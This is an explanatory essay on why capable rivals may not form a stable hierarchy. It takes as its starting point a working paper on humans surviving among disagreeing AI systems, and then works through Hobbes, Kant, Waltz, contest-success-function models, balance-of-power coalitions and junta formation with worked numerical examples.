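# Why capable rivals may not form a stable hierarchy: heterogeneity and the cost of subordination

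## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Most people live under a government, but governments have no government above them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes tried to explain why kings can tolerate having no ruler above them when private persons cannot. The same puzzle arises for any group of agents that can each plan, bargain and fight for themselves, whether they are persons, lords, states or, in recent writing, AI systems. The general question is why one agent sometimes comes to rule the rest and sometimes none does. One proposed answer is that no stable hierarchy forms when the agents differ enough from one another and each would lose too much by subduing, ruling or obeying another.

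Parts of that answer are old, and economists and scholars of international relations have modelled several of them. The combined claim is recent, and both of its conditions are vague unless one specifies how the agents differ and who bears which cost.

### Where the wording comes from

Heterogeneity and the cost of subordination appear together in the online abstract of *The Many Kings Problem*, a working paper that Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul, self-published on the open repository Zenodo on 19 May 2026. The paper is about how humans might survive among superior AI systems, which Song expects to disagree too deeply to act together against humans. Its title refers to a situation in which power and the authority to settle disputes are separated, so that there are "many kings and no king of kings". According to the abstract, this situation occurs wherever capable agents face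 one another under "sufficient heterogeneity and cost of mutual subordination".

Song states these two conditions but does not model them. The paper contains no payoffs, no measure of the cost and no threshold at which heterogeneity becomes sufficient. Song also leaves the phrase out of the abstract printed in the paper. Song comes closest to restating the claim late in the text, writing, without naming a case, that orders of many sovereigns have recurred across eras and continents under three conditions: comparable capability among the rivals, a prohibitive cost of total conflict, and the absence of any single "anchor", or source of final authority, able to subordinate the others.

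That list of conditions is awkward in two ways. One condition, that no agent can subordinate the others, is nearly the outcome that the other conditions should explain. Another, comparable capability, is a kind of similarity, whereas the abstract's condition is heterogeneity. These are consistent only if the agents are similar in strength but differ in something else, which in most of Song's paper is judgment.

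Other work treats related questions more exactly. *Feudal political economy*, by Desierto and Koyama, formally models whether a medieval realm consolidates into one grand coalition or stays fragmented. The outcome depends on each elite member's cost of fighting, the resources each holds, and how much of those resources the ruler can appropriate. Song's claim has no such model, so anyone who wants to test it has to build one.

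### Hierarchy, anarchy and what counts as stable

A hierarchy is a lasting relation in which one agent's decisions bind the others. Winning a battle does not create one, and neither does giving advice that others happen to follow. Anarchy here means the absence of a common authority, not chaos. Two countries with an unguarded border between them live in anarchy, and so do two countries at war. Hegemony is the predominance of one agent over all the others in a system. A hegemon may issue binding orders, or it may be so strong that the others avoid crossing it, so hegemony can exist with or without hierarchy. A balance of power is a distribution of strength and alliances in which no agent can dominate the rest.

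Real cases fall between the pure types. *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) places security relations between states on a continuum from anarchic alliances to hierarchic empires. A relation's place depends on who holds the rights of residual control, meaning the right to decide whatever the parties' agreement leaves open. Lake has also pointed out that a system can be anarchic as a whole without every relation inside it being anarchic. An empire and its colonies can form a strict hierarchy while the empire itself is under no higher authority.

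The claim that no stable hierarchy forms could mean that no rival rules any other, or only that no single rival rules all the others. The first reading is false of almost any system of states. Song's phrase about a king of kings requires only the second, which is also the only one worth defending.

Game theorists usually define "stable" using the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Suppose two neighbors each choose whether to arm, and each does better by arming whatever the other does. Then both arm, and that is an equilibrium even if both would prefer that neither did.

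A game can also have several equilibria. If a lone rebel always loses, universal obedience to a ruler is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by rebelling alone. Universal disobedience may be one too, because a ruler whom nobody else obeys cannot punish anyone. So proving that anarchy is an equilibrium does not show that hierarchy is unstable. The definition of equilibrium also considers only changes by one agent at a time, which is a limitation when several weak agents could act together.

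### Two routes to a ruler and three costs

Hobbes held that sovereign power arises either by force, as when a victor in war spares his enemies on condition that they obey, or by agreement, when people voluntarily submit to a man or an assembly in the hope of protection against everyone else. Anyone who wants to show that no hierarchy will form among rivals has to show that both routes fail, because either conquest or agreement would be enough to create one.

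The routes overlap, because on Hobbes's account conquest also ends in a bargain, though on terrible terms for the captive. Victory alone gives the victor no dominion. A captive in chains owes the captor nothing and may justly break out and kill him. The captive becomes a subject only by promising obedience in exchange for life and bodily liberty, and after that the victor can stop guarding him. Lake also treats hierarchy between states as a bargain, in which the dominant state supplies order and security and the subordinate state complies.

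"Subordination cost" is the total cost of placing one agent under another, and it has three parts. The cost of subduing is what the would-be ruler spends to defeat a rival. The cost of rule is what the ruler spends to keep a defeated or consenting agent obedient. The cost of submission is what the subject loses by obeying, including the risk that the ruler will exploit it later.

A little bookkeeping shows why the parts need separating. Let A be the would-be ruler and B the would-be subject. Write G for what B's obedience is worth to A, P for what A's protection is worth to B, and S, R and L for the costs of subduing, rule and submission, all measured against going on without a ruler. Conquest pays A when

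G > S + R.

B's loss L does not enter A's sum, although a rival with more to lose will presumably fight harder and so raise S. In the case of consent there is no fight, and S drops out, but now B has to come out ahead as well. If A pays B some compensation t, A accepts as long as t is below G − R, and B accepts as long as t is above L − P. Some payment satisfies both when

G + P > R + L.

Suppose B's obedience is worth 10 to A, subduing B would cost A 9, and ruling B would cost A 4. Protection is worth 3 to B, and submission costs B 8. Conquest would lose A 3, so A does not attack. A deal is still possible, because A gains if it pays B less than 6 and B gains if it receives more than 5. Now suppose B worries that A will stop paying once B has disarmed, and this raises B's cost of submission to 10. B then needs more than 7, but A will still pay less than 6, so the two stay independent. Economists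 and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

We can therefore conclude very little from the total of S, R and L, because a rival can be very hard to conquer yet willing to join, or easy to conquer yet strongly opposed to being ruled. Only the cost of rule appears in both inequalities, though it is usually lower for a ruler by consent than for a conqueror. Rulers can also try to reduce it. Hobbes gives the example of the Romans, who granted conquered peoples the privileges and name of Romans, and seats in the Senate, to make their rule easier to accept.

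In Lake's 1996 theory, governance costs rise as a relation becomes more hierarchic, while the expected costs of opportunism (one party's taking advantage of the other) fall, and a state weighs the two when it chooses an arrangement. Lake later compared many countries and found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defense, relative to the size of their economies, than other states do. That is a correlation, but it fits the idea that some states trade part of their sovereignty for protection. In the terms above, P is not zero, and an account of subordination that includes only its costs will predict too much anarchy.

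In Song's phrase, "mutual" means that the cost is high whichever agent would be on top. A small state may be unable to conquer a large neighbor that could conquer it in a week. The cost is then high in only one direction, and a hierarchy can form with the large state on top. The cost has to be checked for each ordered pair of ruler and subject, of which there are six among three agents and twenty among five. No agent can rule all the others if each faces at least one rival whose subordination would be too costly. But any pair with a low cost in one direction is still a danger, because a ruler that absorbs a weak rival may gain the means to take on a strong one.

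### What the agents differ in

Heterogeneity is harder to define than cost. Agents can differ in strength (the resources they can bring to a contest), in skill (how much they get out of given resources) and in aims (what they want). They can also differ in judgment, which covers what they believe, what they count as evidence and whose authority they regard as legitimate. Song insists on separating aims from judgment, arguing that clever agents who merely want different things should be able to find a bargain that leaves all of them better off. The bookkeeping above suggests that this is too optimistic, since a bargain both sides want can still fail when neither trusts the other to keep it.

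The four kinds of difference need not work in the same direction. A large difference in strength favors hierarchy because it makes conquest easier. The effect of a difference in skill depends on the skill, since a rival who is better at fighting is a threat, while one who is better at farming is worth having as a subject or a trading partner.

An agent presumably loses more by obeying a ruler whose aims differ from its own. In Hobbes, however, two men become enemies when they desire the same thing and cannot both have it. Agents whose aims differ enough not to collide might have little reason to fight or to set up a judge between them.

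Differences in judgment are the most troublesome case for Song. They may well stop the rivals from agreeing on a ruler, as Song expects, but they can also make it easier for an outsider or a united faction to conquer them. Hobbes observes, in explaining why a crowd without a ruler cannot defend itself, that people who disagree about the best use of their strength hinder one another, and that "a very few that agree together" can easily subdue them.

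Difference also does not always hinder a ruler who is already in place. *Beyond anarchy*, a 2018 article in *International Theory*, classifies political orders partly by the "heterogeneity of contracting", which is roughly whether the center deals with all its parts on the same terms or strikes a separate bargain with each. Empires typically strike separate bargains, and a center that can tailor its terms in this way can tolerate a good deal of variety among its parts.

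### Hobbes, Kant and Waltz

The best-known argument from near-equality is in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes grants that people differ in strength, but says "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in wits, and half-jokingly offers as proof that nearly everyone is content with his own share. Still, people who each think themselves wiser than their neighbors will not readily defer to them.

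Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, and that this leads to war. Since nobody can trust the others, the reasonable course is to strike first and master as many people as possible, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. Near-equals reach no stable balance, and life becomes so bad that they agree to hand their power to a sovereign. Hobbes's individuals are very hard to subdue one by one, but they still form a hierarchy by consent because the alternative is worse, so high costs of conquest are not sufficient for lasting anarchy.

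Sovereigns also live without a common power, and they face each other "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies across them. But their subjects can work in safety behind the forts, so the lack of a common ruler does not cause the misery that drives individuals to form a state. Hobbes takes into account how bad it is to have no ruler, which Song's two conditions leave out. By his reasoning, if wars between sovereigns destroyed their subjects' industry, sovereigns would have much the same reason as individuals to seek a common ruler.

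*Choosing anarchy* (Kim and Wolford, 2014) reaches a related result with a game-theoretic model in which parties either enforce agreements themselves or delegate punishment to a third party at an upfront cost. The parties choose government when they interact densely, the cost of integration is low and violations are hard to predict. If any of these conditions fails, they draw borders instead. Anarchy in this model is a choice and need not reflect a failure to cooperate.

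Hobbes also offers a rough test of independence. A family, he writes, is not properly a commonwealth unless it is strong enough that nobody can subdue it "without the hazard of war". No fixed number of defenders guarantees this. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not plain enough to tempt him to attack. In small groups, a few extra men on one side can decide the outcome, which encourages invasion. Uncertainty about the outcome thus deters a would-be conqueror, and equal strength is only one possible source of that uncertainty.

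Immanuel Kant shifted the argument from the difficulty of conquest to the difficulty of rule. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, the First Supplement to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he grants that every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world. But he argues that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. This argument concerns whether a hierarchy lasts and is compatible with one forming. Kant also asserts the loss of vigor without demonstrating it, and the force of his argument depends heavily on how quickly that loss sets in.

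Kant is also the early writer who comes closest to making heterogeneity a cause. He says nature uses differences of language and religion to keep peoples from mixing. He admits that these differences also breed hatred and supply pretexts for war, and he relies on the progress of civilization to bring a peace based on the "equilibrium in liveliest competition" of the separate powers. In the same text he maintains that even "a race of devils, if only they are intelligent", could set up a state by arranging their selfish inclinations so that they check one another. If he is right about the devils, conflicting aims do not by themselves rule out a common authority. Kant's nations stay apart because of their number and spread, together with differences that run deeper than selfishness. He says that nature's guarantee is not certain enough to predict the future.

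The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its barest form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He distinguishes domestic politics, where some are entitled to command and others must obey, from international politics, where no state is entitled to command another. He argues that balances of power tend to form wherever the order is anarchic and its members want to survive. When one state grows too strong, the others build up their own arms or ally against it because it threatens them, which scholars call balancing. Joining the strongest, or bandwagoning, makes sense in a contest for the leadership of a party, where the losers survive and may share in the spoils, but among states it strengthens a power that may later turn against its helpers.

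In Waltz's theory, states differ in capability and in nothing else that matters. They perform the same functions, and the theory sets aside their ideologies and forms of government. Of the three parts of subordination cost, it includes fear of the strongest but gives no explicit account of what conquest or rule would cost. If Waltz is right, states with identical aims and judgment would still balance against whichever of them pulled ahead, and most of what Song means by heterogeneity would not be needed to explain it.

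## When conquering a rival costs more than it brings

Waltz's theory gives states a reason to fear conquest but doesn't measure what the conqueror would lose. An example with invented numbers shows how those losses can keep one rival from conquering the other. A and B hold 50 units of resources each. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner takes everything the loser had.

If keeping B obedient after a defeat costs nothing, A can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60 from a war. A already has 50, so it gains by attacking only if the fighting costs it less than 10. If A would have to spend 20 on garrisons and officials to keep B obedient, winning would leave it with 80. Its expected return would then be 0.6 × 80 = 48, so attacking would leave it worse off even if the fighting cost nothing. With costless fighting, A breaks even when ruling B costs about 16.7, since 0.6 × (100 − 16.7) = 50.

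More generally, let a and b be what A and B hold, and p A's chance of winning. A pays the cost of fighting, c, whether it wins or loses, and the cost of rule, R, only if it wins. Attack pays when

p(a + b − R) − c > a,

which is the same as

p(b − R) > c + (1 − p)a.

The right-hand side is the full cost of subduing B. It includes the cost of fighting and the risk that A loses everything it has, which is 0.4 × 50 = 20 in the example. When victory is certain, that risk is zero and the condition becomes the earlier one, G > S + R.

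B has even less reason to attack, since it could expect 40 at best. So neither attacks, although A is stronger. This depends heavily on A's chance of winning. If it rose to 0.9, A would gain by attacking with a cost of rule of up to 44. A unit of fighting cost deters A more than a unit of the cost of rule, because A bears fighting costs even if it loses. At the original odds, a fighting cost of 5 halves the break-even cost of rule, to about 8.3.

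*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models two states bargaining over territory and values war in much the same way, as the chance of winning minus the cost of fighting. A state does not attack if the share it expects from war, minus that cost, is less than its present share. Peace therefore depends on whether possessions match power, not on equality as such. If A had started with 60 of the 100, a 0.6 chance of winning everything would have given it no reason to fight. The winner in this model takes the whole territory and governs it at no cost, so if ruling were costly, there would be more cases in which neither state attacks.

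### How effort becomes victory

The probability of 0.6 was an assumption. Economists derive such odds from a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most popular version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying. If the two sides put in efforts F₁ and F₂, the first side's chance is

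p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort affects the outcome. A side that puts in twice its rival's effort wins with probability 0.59 if m is 0.5, 0.67 if m is 1, and 0.89 if m is 3. If p represents a share of the prize instead of a probability of winning, the weaker side keeps 41 percent when m is 0.5 and 11 percent when m is 3.

Military technology partly determines m. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that such changes affect the size of political units. *To Prey or Not to Prey* (Wittenberg, 2008) adds that m is lower where wealth is hard to store or transport, for example where there are no grain silos. Both readings of history are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of m.

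A fight favors the richer side on average when m is above 1 and the poorer side when m is below 1. Suppose two rivals with 60 and 40 each stake everything on one fight, and the winner keeps the full 100. At m = 1, the richer side wins with probability 0.6 and expects 60, exactly what it started with. At m = 3 it expects 77. At m = 0.5 it expects only 55, and the poorer side gains what the richer one loses. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding". Low decisiveness thus removes the strong side's motive to attack, but it can give the weak side one, and then only the costs of fighting and ruling deter an attack.

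### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

In *Anarchy and its breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer makes decisiveness central to his account of when anarchy lasts. His examples of anarchy include struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. He argues that such relationships can be stable in some environments but not all.

In the model, each contender divides its resources between production and fighting. Fighting determines how much of the total resource base each side controls, and production on that base yields income. For example, if two farmers fight over land and live on what they grow, the one who fights more gets more land but has less effort left to work it. Wittenberg points out that in most related models, the rivals fight over finished output instead. The difference matters because land won in one round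 can provide resources for fighting in the next.

With two equally skilled contenders whose income is proportional to productive effort, the solution is short. Let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions of their resources that they spend on fighting. The division of land settles down when the fighting reproduces the same division that paid for it. For m below 1, this happens when

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m)).

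Each side then chooses the fraction that gives it the highest income. The first side's income is p₁(1 − f₁) times the total base. In equilibrium both choose

f = m/(2 − m).

The rivals spend a third of their resources on fighting at m = 0.5 and two thirds at m = 0.8. This share approaches 100% as m approaches 1.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only under two conditions, one of which is that decisiveness is low enough. In this version, that means m below 1. Otherwise a small lead grows. If one side has 55 percent of the land, the other has 45, and both keep committing the same fraction of what they hold, then at m = 0.5 the leader's share falls to 52.5 percent in the next round and keeps falling toward half. At m = 2 it rises to 60 percent, then 69, then 83, then 96.

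Incomes also have to stay above subsistence, and this condition may fail first. If the total base is 100, each side earns 33 at m = 0.5 but only 17 at m = 0.8. Contenders who need 20 to survive could not sustain anarchy once m passed 0.75, even though a lead by either side would not yet grow.

When m is above 1, anarchy breaks down in this model without producing a hierarchy, because one contender ends up with all the resources and the other with none, so nobody remains to obey. The winner also bears no cost of governing what it has taken. The opening example suggests that the cost of rule could still protect a rival. Even if A were certain to win and could fight at no cost, it would not gain by conquering B if ruling B cost more than the 50 that B holds. This protects B only from an attacker who wants its wealth, since one who wants to be safe from B may be satisfied with destroying it.

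The threshold also depends on treating each contender as a single decision-maker. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) models groups with a collective action problem, in which each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, a mix of fighting and production remains stable even when decisiveness is above 1 and income requirements are strict. Presumably, members who bear the cost of fighting but share the spoils fight less hard than a unified contender would. The number of groups that can coexist falls as decisiveness rises and grows with the cost of fighting. This supports the claim that costly conflict preserves independence, but it makes the exact value of m at which anarchy ends much less important.

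### When the gap in effort matters

In the ratio form, 20 soldiers against 10 have the same odds as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference in effort:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F₂ − F₁))).

Here k plays the same role as m, and a larger k increases the effect of each unit of advantage. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning under each formula for the same four contests.

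| Efforts | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 110 against 100 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 200 against 100 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 100 against 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

According to Hirshleifer, the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effectiveness, while the difference form suits terrain with refuges, where information is poor and the winning side gets tired or distracted. A side that makes no effort loses everything under the ratio form, however small the opposing force. Under the difference form it keeps something, because the victor has to work to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. That work is close to what "the cost of rule" means here.

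The difference form also makes extra troops most valuable when the sides are nearly level, which Hirshleifer thinks fits military experience better. He cites T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the returns to extra force generally began to diminish near equal strength. Results from the ratio form, however, do not depend on the units of effort, and Wittenberg gives this as a reason economists use it more.

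Whether unarmed peace is possible depends on the formula. Under the ratio form it is impossible, because if both sides are unarmed, the first to acquire a single weapon raises its share from half to everything. Under the difference form, a single weapon brings only a small gain, which may be less than the weapon costs. Hirshleifer shows that two rivals who both value the prize at V will stay unarmed if V is no more than 4/k, which is 100 when k = 0.04.

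He also finds that the same formula that allows peace between unarmed equals allows one side to submit without a fight. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, again with k = 0.04, the first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second side still keeps about 7 percent of the prize, and it would have to spend more than it gained to increase that share.

Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, completed the analysis. Each combination of stakes leads to exactly one equilibrium: peace, submission, insurgency or war. In an insurgency, the stronger side maintains a fixed force, while the weaker side randomizes between doing nothing and attacking with an even larger force. The stronger side dominates but cannot quite make its rival give up, so it has to continue to maintain its force. Ewerhart identifies better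 weapons as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its resolution. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, uses the difference form to study whether power ends up in a few hands in the long run.

### Offense, defense and distance

Both formulas, as written above, treat a unit of effort as equally useful for attack and defense. In practice a wall or a mountain pass helps mainly the defender. The offense-defense balance is the relative cost of taking something and of holding it. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use a version of the ratio form that can express it, with a weight ψ between 0 and 1 for one side's advantage in geography or technology:

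p₁ = ψF₁ᵐ / (ψF₁ᵐ + (1 − ψ)F₂ᵐ).

An attacker with ψ = 0.25 has a one in four chance of winning when both sides make equal effort. To reach even odds, it needs three times the defender's effort at m = 1, nine times at m = 0.5, and only 1.4 times at m = 3. Good defensive ground is therefore most valuable when fighting is indecisive, and highly decisive weapons remove much of its value.

A defensive advantage can make it costly for each rival to subdue the other, even when they are unequal. Suppose A puts in twice as much effort as B, m = 1, and the attacker's effort has a weight of 0.25 against 0.75 for the defender's. A then wins with probability 0.4 when it attacks B, and B wins with probability 0.14 when it attacks A. Song's condition of comparable capability is therefore stricter than necessary, because rivals of quite different strength can each be likely to repel the other's attack.

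Distance has a similar effect. An attacker that uses up half its effort on moving and supplying its army arrives with half its strength, which turns a two-to-one advantage into an even fight. If it wins, it also has to supply a garrison over the same distance, which makes ruling more expensive. Powell quotes the political scientist Quincy Wright, who expected great instability between two states unless they were nearly equal or their frontiers were "widely separated or difficult to pass".

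The order in which rivals arm also matters. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, report a result by Martin Kolmar on a contest in which one player owns a prize and the other tries to steal it. If the owner can invest in defense before the thief invests in attack, the owner can deter theft completely. This holds most clearly when the investment is purely defensive. In Boyce and Bruner's own model, guns protect their owner's crops but also help to steal the neighbor's. A rival who acquires such weapons for safety also becomes more dangerous to others.

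### Waste, threats and plunder

The opening example assumed that peace uses no resources, but armed rivals spend resources on it every year. In Hirshleifer's model, at m = 0.8, two contenders with combined resources of 100 spend 67 on fighting and have 33 left. A single authority that spent 20 on keeping order would leave 80. Independence is still an equilibrium here, although the two could be much better off if they agreed on terms.

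This waste also weakens the case against conquest. In the same example, each side has an income of only 17. Suppose one side could force a final war with even odds, fighting cost nothing, and that side could disarm after winning. It would then gain from war as long as ruling the loser cost less than about 67. Heavy arming makes peace less valuable, so a cost of rule that would deter conquest between two lightly armed rivals may not deter it between two heavily armed ones.

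Skaperdas finds that greater decisiveness always means more guns and less output when rivals fight over output. In that model, equal rivals spend a third of all resources on arms when decisiveness (m) is 0.5 and half when it is 1. Wittenberg finds that losses are small when efforts to seize wealth are ineffective, or when they are effective but one side is too marginal to compete. Losses are greatest when seizure is effective and the rivals are unequal in power, but not extremely so. By this measure, a very unequal relationship can waste less than a contest between near-equals, though the weaker side may get very little of what is saved.

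Actual military budgets are far smaller than in these models. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3 percent of world output, with Saudi Arabia near 7 percent. Either fighting between most states is much less decisive than the examples assume, or trade, alliances and norms keep military spending low. Wars themselves are more expensive. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research on 115 conflicts that finds a cumulative loss of 13 percent of output over the ten years after a conflict begins, and 20 percent for civil wars. They also cite an estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States alone 4 to 6 trillion dollars. American forces and their allies toppled both governments within months, so presumably much of this was the cost of ruling the two countries.

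But a strong rival may not need to fight. If A and B again have 50 each, ruling is free and fighting costs each of them 5, A expects 55 from a war and B expects 35. Both would prefer a settlement in which B hands over between 5 and 15. Skaperdas describes tribute of this kind, which the weaker side pays under the threat of war. But Powell adds that a stronger side will also demand more, so its rival may still refuse. A single payment does not amount to hierarchy, but if A can repeat the threat and dictate what B does, B has become A's subject without a war.

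A high cost of rule weakens this threat. If ruling B costs 20, A expects only 43 from a war of conquest, so B can safely refuse to pay. But if A could carry off 45 of B's 50 after a victory and then go home, it would expect 0.6 × 95 − 5 = 52, which is more than it has now. B would then have good reason to pay A to stay away, even though A would not profit from governing B.

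## When the weaker combine against the strongest

With two rivals, peace depends on whether either would gain by defeating the other. With three, each must also consider whether the winner of a fight between the other two would attack it next. Suppose three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, and the larger side wins every fight and takes everything the loser had. The strongest state would beat either of the others alone. If it absorbed the weakest, it would have 200 units, and the middle state, with 100, could not resist it. The middle state therefore has good reason to defend the weakest while their combined 180 units still exceed the strongest state's 120.

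When the larger side always wins a fight, decisiveness is at its extreme, equivalent to an infinitely large m in the ratio form. Two contenders in Hirshleifer's model could not both stay independent then. Fighting and ruling also use up no resources in the example, so subordination cost protects no state. The two weaker states survive only because each needs the other to exist.

### Essential agents

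*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) turned this reasoning into a general model. In the model, national leaders want as many resources as they can get, but they put their state's survival first. Resources and power are the same thing, and no outside authority enforces promises. According to *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989), the model's only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary.

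Let R be the total of all resources. A coalition is winning if it holds more than R/2, because it then outweighs everyone outside it. It is minimal winning if losing any one member would stop it from winning. An agent is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, meaning that some group needs its resources to win.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish system stability, in which no state faces a loss of sovereignty, from resource stability, in which, in addition, the distribution of resources can change only through differences in economic growth. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, describes a resource-stable system as frozen. In a system that is only system-stable, all the members survive, but they can gain or lose resources. The claim that no single ruler emerges is weaker than either kind of stability, because a system can lose several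 members and still have no ruler.

In the example, R/2 is 150. No state reaches that alone, but every pair exceeds it, with combined totals of 220, 200 and 180. Every pair is therefore a minimal winning coalition, and all three states are essential. Niou and Ordeshook's main result is that an essential state can keep its sovereignty, though it may have to give up some resources to do so.

Suppose the states with 120 and 100 units threaten to divide up the weakest. If either came out of the division with more than 150, it could take over its former partner. The only division safe for both gives 30 units to the strongest and 50 to the other, leaving each with 150. The weakest can therefore offer 30 units to the strongest straight away, which is the most the strongest could safely gain from the war.

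The distribution then becomes (150, 100, 50), and nobody can profitably attack. The leader has only as much as the other two combined, and those two cannot risk fighting each other, because any resources the leader gained as a result would make it stronger than both together. The transfer therefore replaced (120, 100, 80), which was system-stable but not resource-stable, with a distribution that is both.

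With four states holding (100, 100, 90, 10), R/2 is again 150, but the smallest state is not essential. Any two of the large states can win without it, and no large state can win with only its help. If one of them absorbs it, the result might be (110, 100, 90), in which the other two are still essential and so have no reason to give up resources to rescue it. The small state can't secure its safety by giving up its own resources either, since its 10 units would not bring any other state near 150. The others can therefore eliminate it, leaving three states.

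A small state can still be essential. In (145, 145, 10), the smallest state is essential because whichever larger state it joins, the two will hold 155 of the 300 units. It can also freeze the system by giving one of the larger states 5 units, which brings that state to exactly half the total.

The danger to the small state in (100, 100, 90, 10) also depends on how the large ones respond to an attack that doesn't threaten them. Horowitz (2001), also titled *The Balance of Power*, shows that balancing can in theory protect more states than this, and more completely. If every threatened country must be able to serve as a crucial coalition partner in deterring any threat, no member of a minimal winning coalition loses any resources. Under the weaker and more traditional assumption that some coalition must be available to deter any threat, even countries outside the minimal winning coalitions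 lose nothing. The state with 10 units would then be safe, but only if two of the large states could be relied on to stop the third from taking resources that neither of them needs.

These results show what is possible. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compare their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics and conclude only that there is at least one world in which a balance of power guarantees sovereignty. That refutes the view that anarchy among power-seeking agents must end in conquest, but it doesn't tell us how often real agents behave this way.

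### Allies who cannot trust each other

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studied a similar contest in which conquest takes time and states can redirect their forces meanwhile. Two states attack a third, which directs its forces against one of them. The unopposed attacker gradually absorbs the victim's resources. When that attacker is about to outgrow every other state, the other attacker has more to fear from its ally than from the victim, and changes sides. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect their forces.

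Powell and Niou each pointed out to Wagner that the victim would lose less by transferring just enough resources to the unopposed attacker to bring it to half of the total, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Wagner replies that this works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. If the other attacker can respond, it can make a counter-offer, and both it and the victim would prefer to join forces against the recipient if the recipient tried to exploit the deal. The victim survives either way, but the two models differ on who ends up with its resources.

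Wagner finds that when one state's gain is always another's loss, systems with two, three, four or five members can all be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. One reason may be that three agents are all essential whenever none holds half or more of the total, because any two of them then hold more than half. With two agents, only an exact tie protects the weaker one, and with four, one may be dispensable, like the state with 10 units above.

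A stable system can still be prone to war. Motin compared three historical systems with three great powers: the Hellenistic kingdoms after Alexander the Great, China's Three Kingdoms and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties. The two weaker powers strongly tended to ally against the strongest. But Motin also concludes that systems of three are more prone to devastating wars among great powers than systems with two or with more than three. When one of the three collapses, each of the other two has a pressing interest in seizing as much of it as possible.

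Wagner also finds, surprisingly, that conflict of interest promotes stability. If states had no objection to one another's gains, an attacker would have no reason to stop its ally from absorbing the victim. A greater ability to make binding agreements, meanwhile, may reduce stability. If the states with 120 and 100 could bind themselves to divide the third state equally and then leave each other alone, they could safely eliminate it. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example of rivalry between victors protecting a defeated state.

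The commitment problem can keep a weak agent from submitting to a strong one, and it can also keep strong agents from dividing a weak one among themselves.

Wagner also finds that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. The distribution (150, 100, 50) is very unequal but does not change, while in (100, 100, 100) any two states can threaten the third. In these models, peace among three agents requires only that none has more than half of the total, so Song's condition of comparable capability is not necessary.

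### Coalitions that turn on their own members

An alliance that has defeated the strongest agent may then purge its own weaker members. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this danger for a ruling group in a society without institutions that can enforce promises. In the simplest version, a coalition with more than half of the total power can take control. It then removes everyone else, and they lose their power for good. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the smallest ruling coalition in which it would be safe.

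A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it could remove the rest and then be safe from a further purge. The definition refers to itself, but we can apply it first to single agents, who have nobody to purge them, and then to larger and larger coalitions.

Three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the 12 units, so none can rule alone. If the agents with 3 and 4 combine to remove the agent with 5, the stronger partner then has 4 of the remaining 7 units, which is more than half, so it removes its ally. The same would happen in the other two pairs. The weaker agent in each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three survive, although each would be glad to be rid of the other two.

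If the three agents' strengths are (4, 4, 4), two can safely remove the third, because neither then has more than half of the remaining 8 units. With (3, 4, 8), the strongest has more than half of the 15 units and rules alone. All three therefore survive only if they are unequal, but not so unequal that one outweighs the other two combined. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, because a two-person junta is safe only if its members are exactly equal, while a three-person junta can be safe under many different distributions of power.

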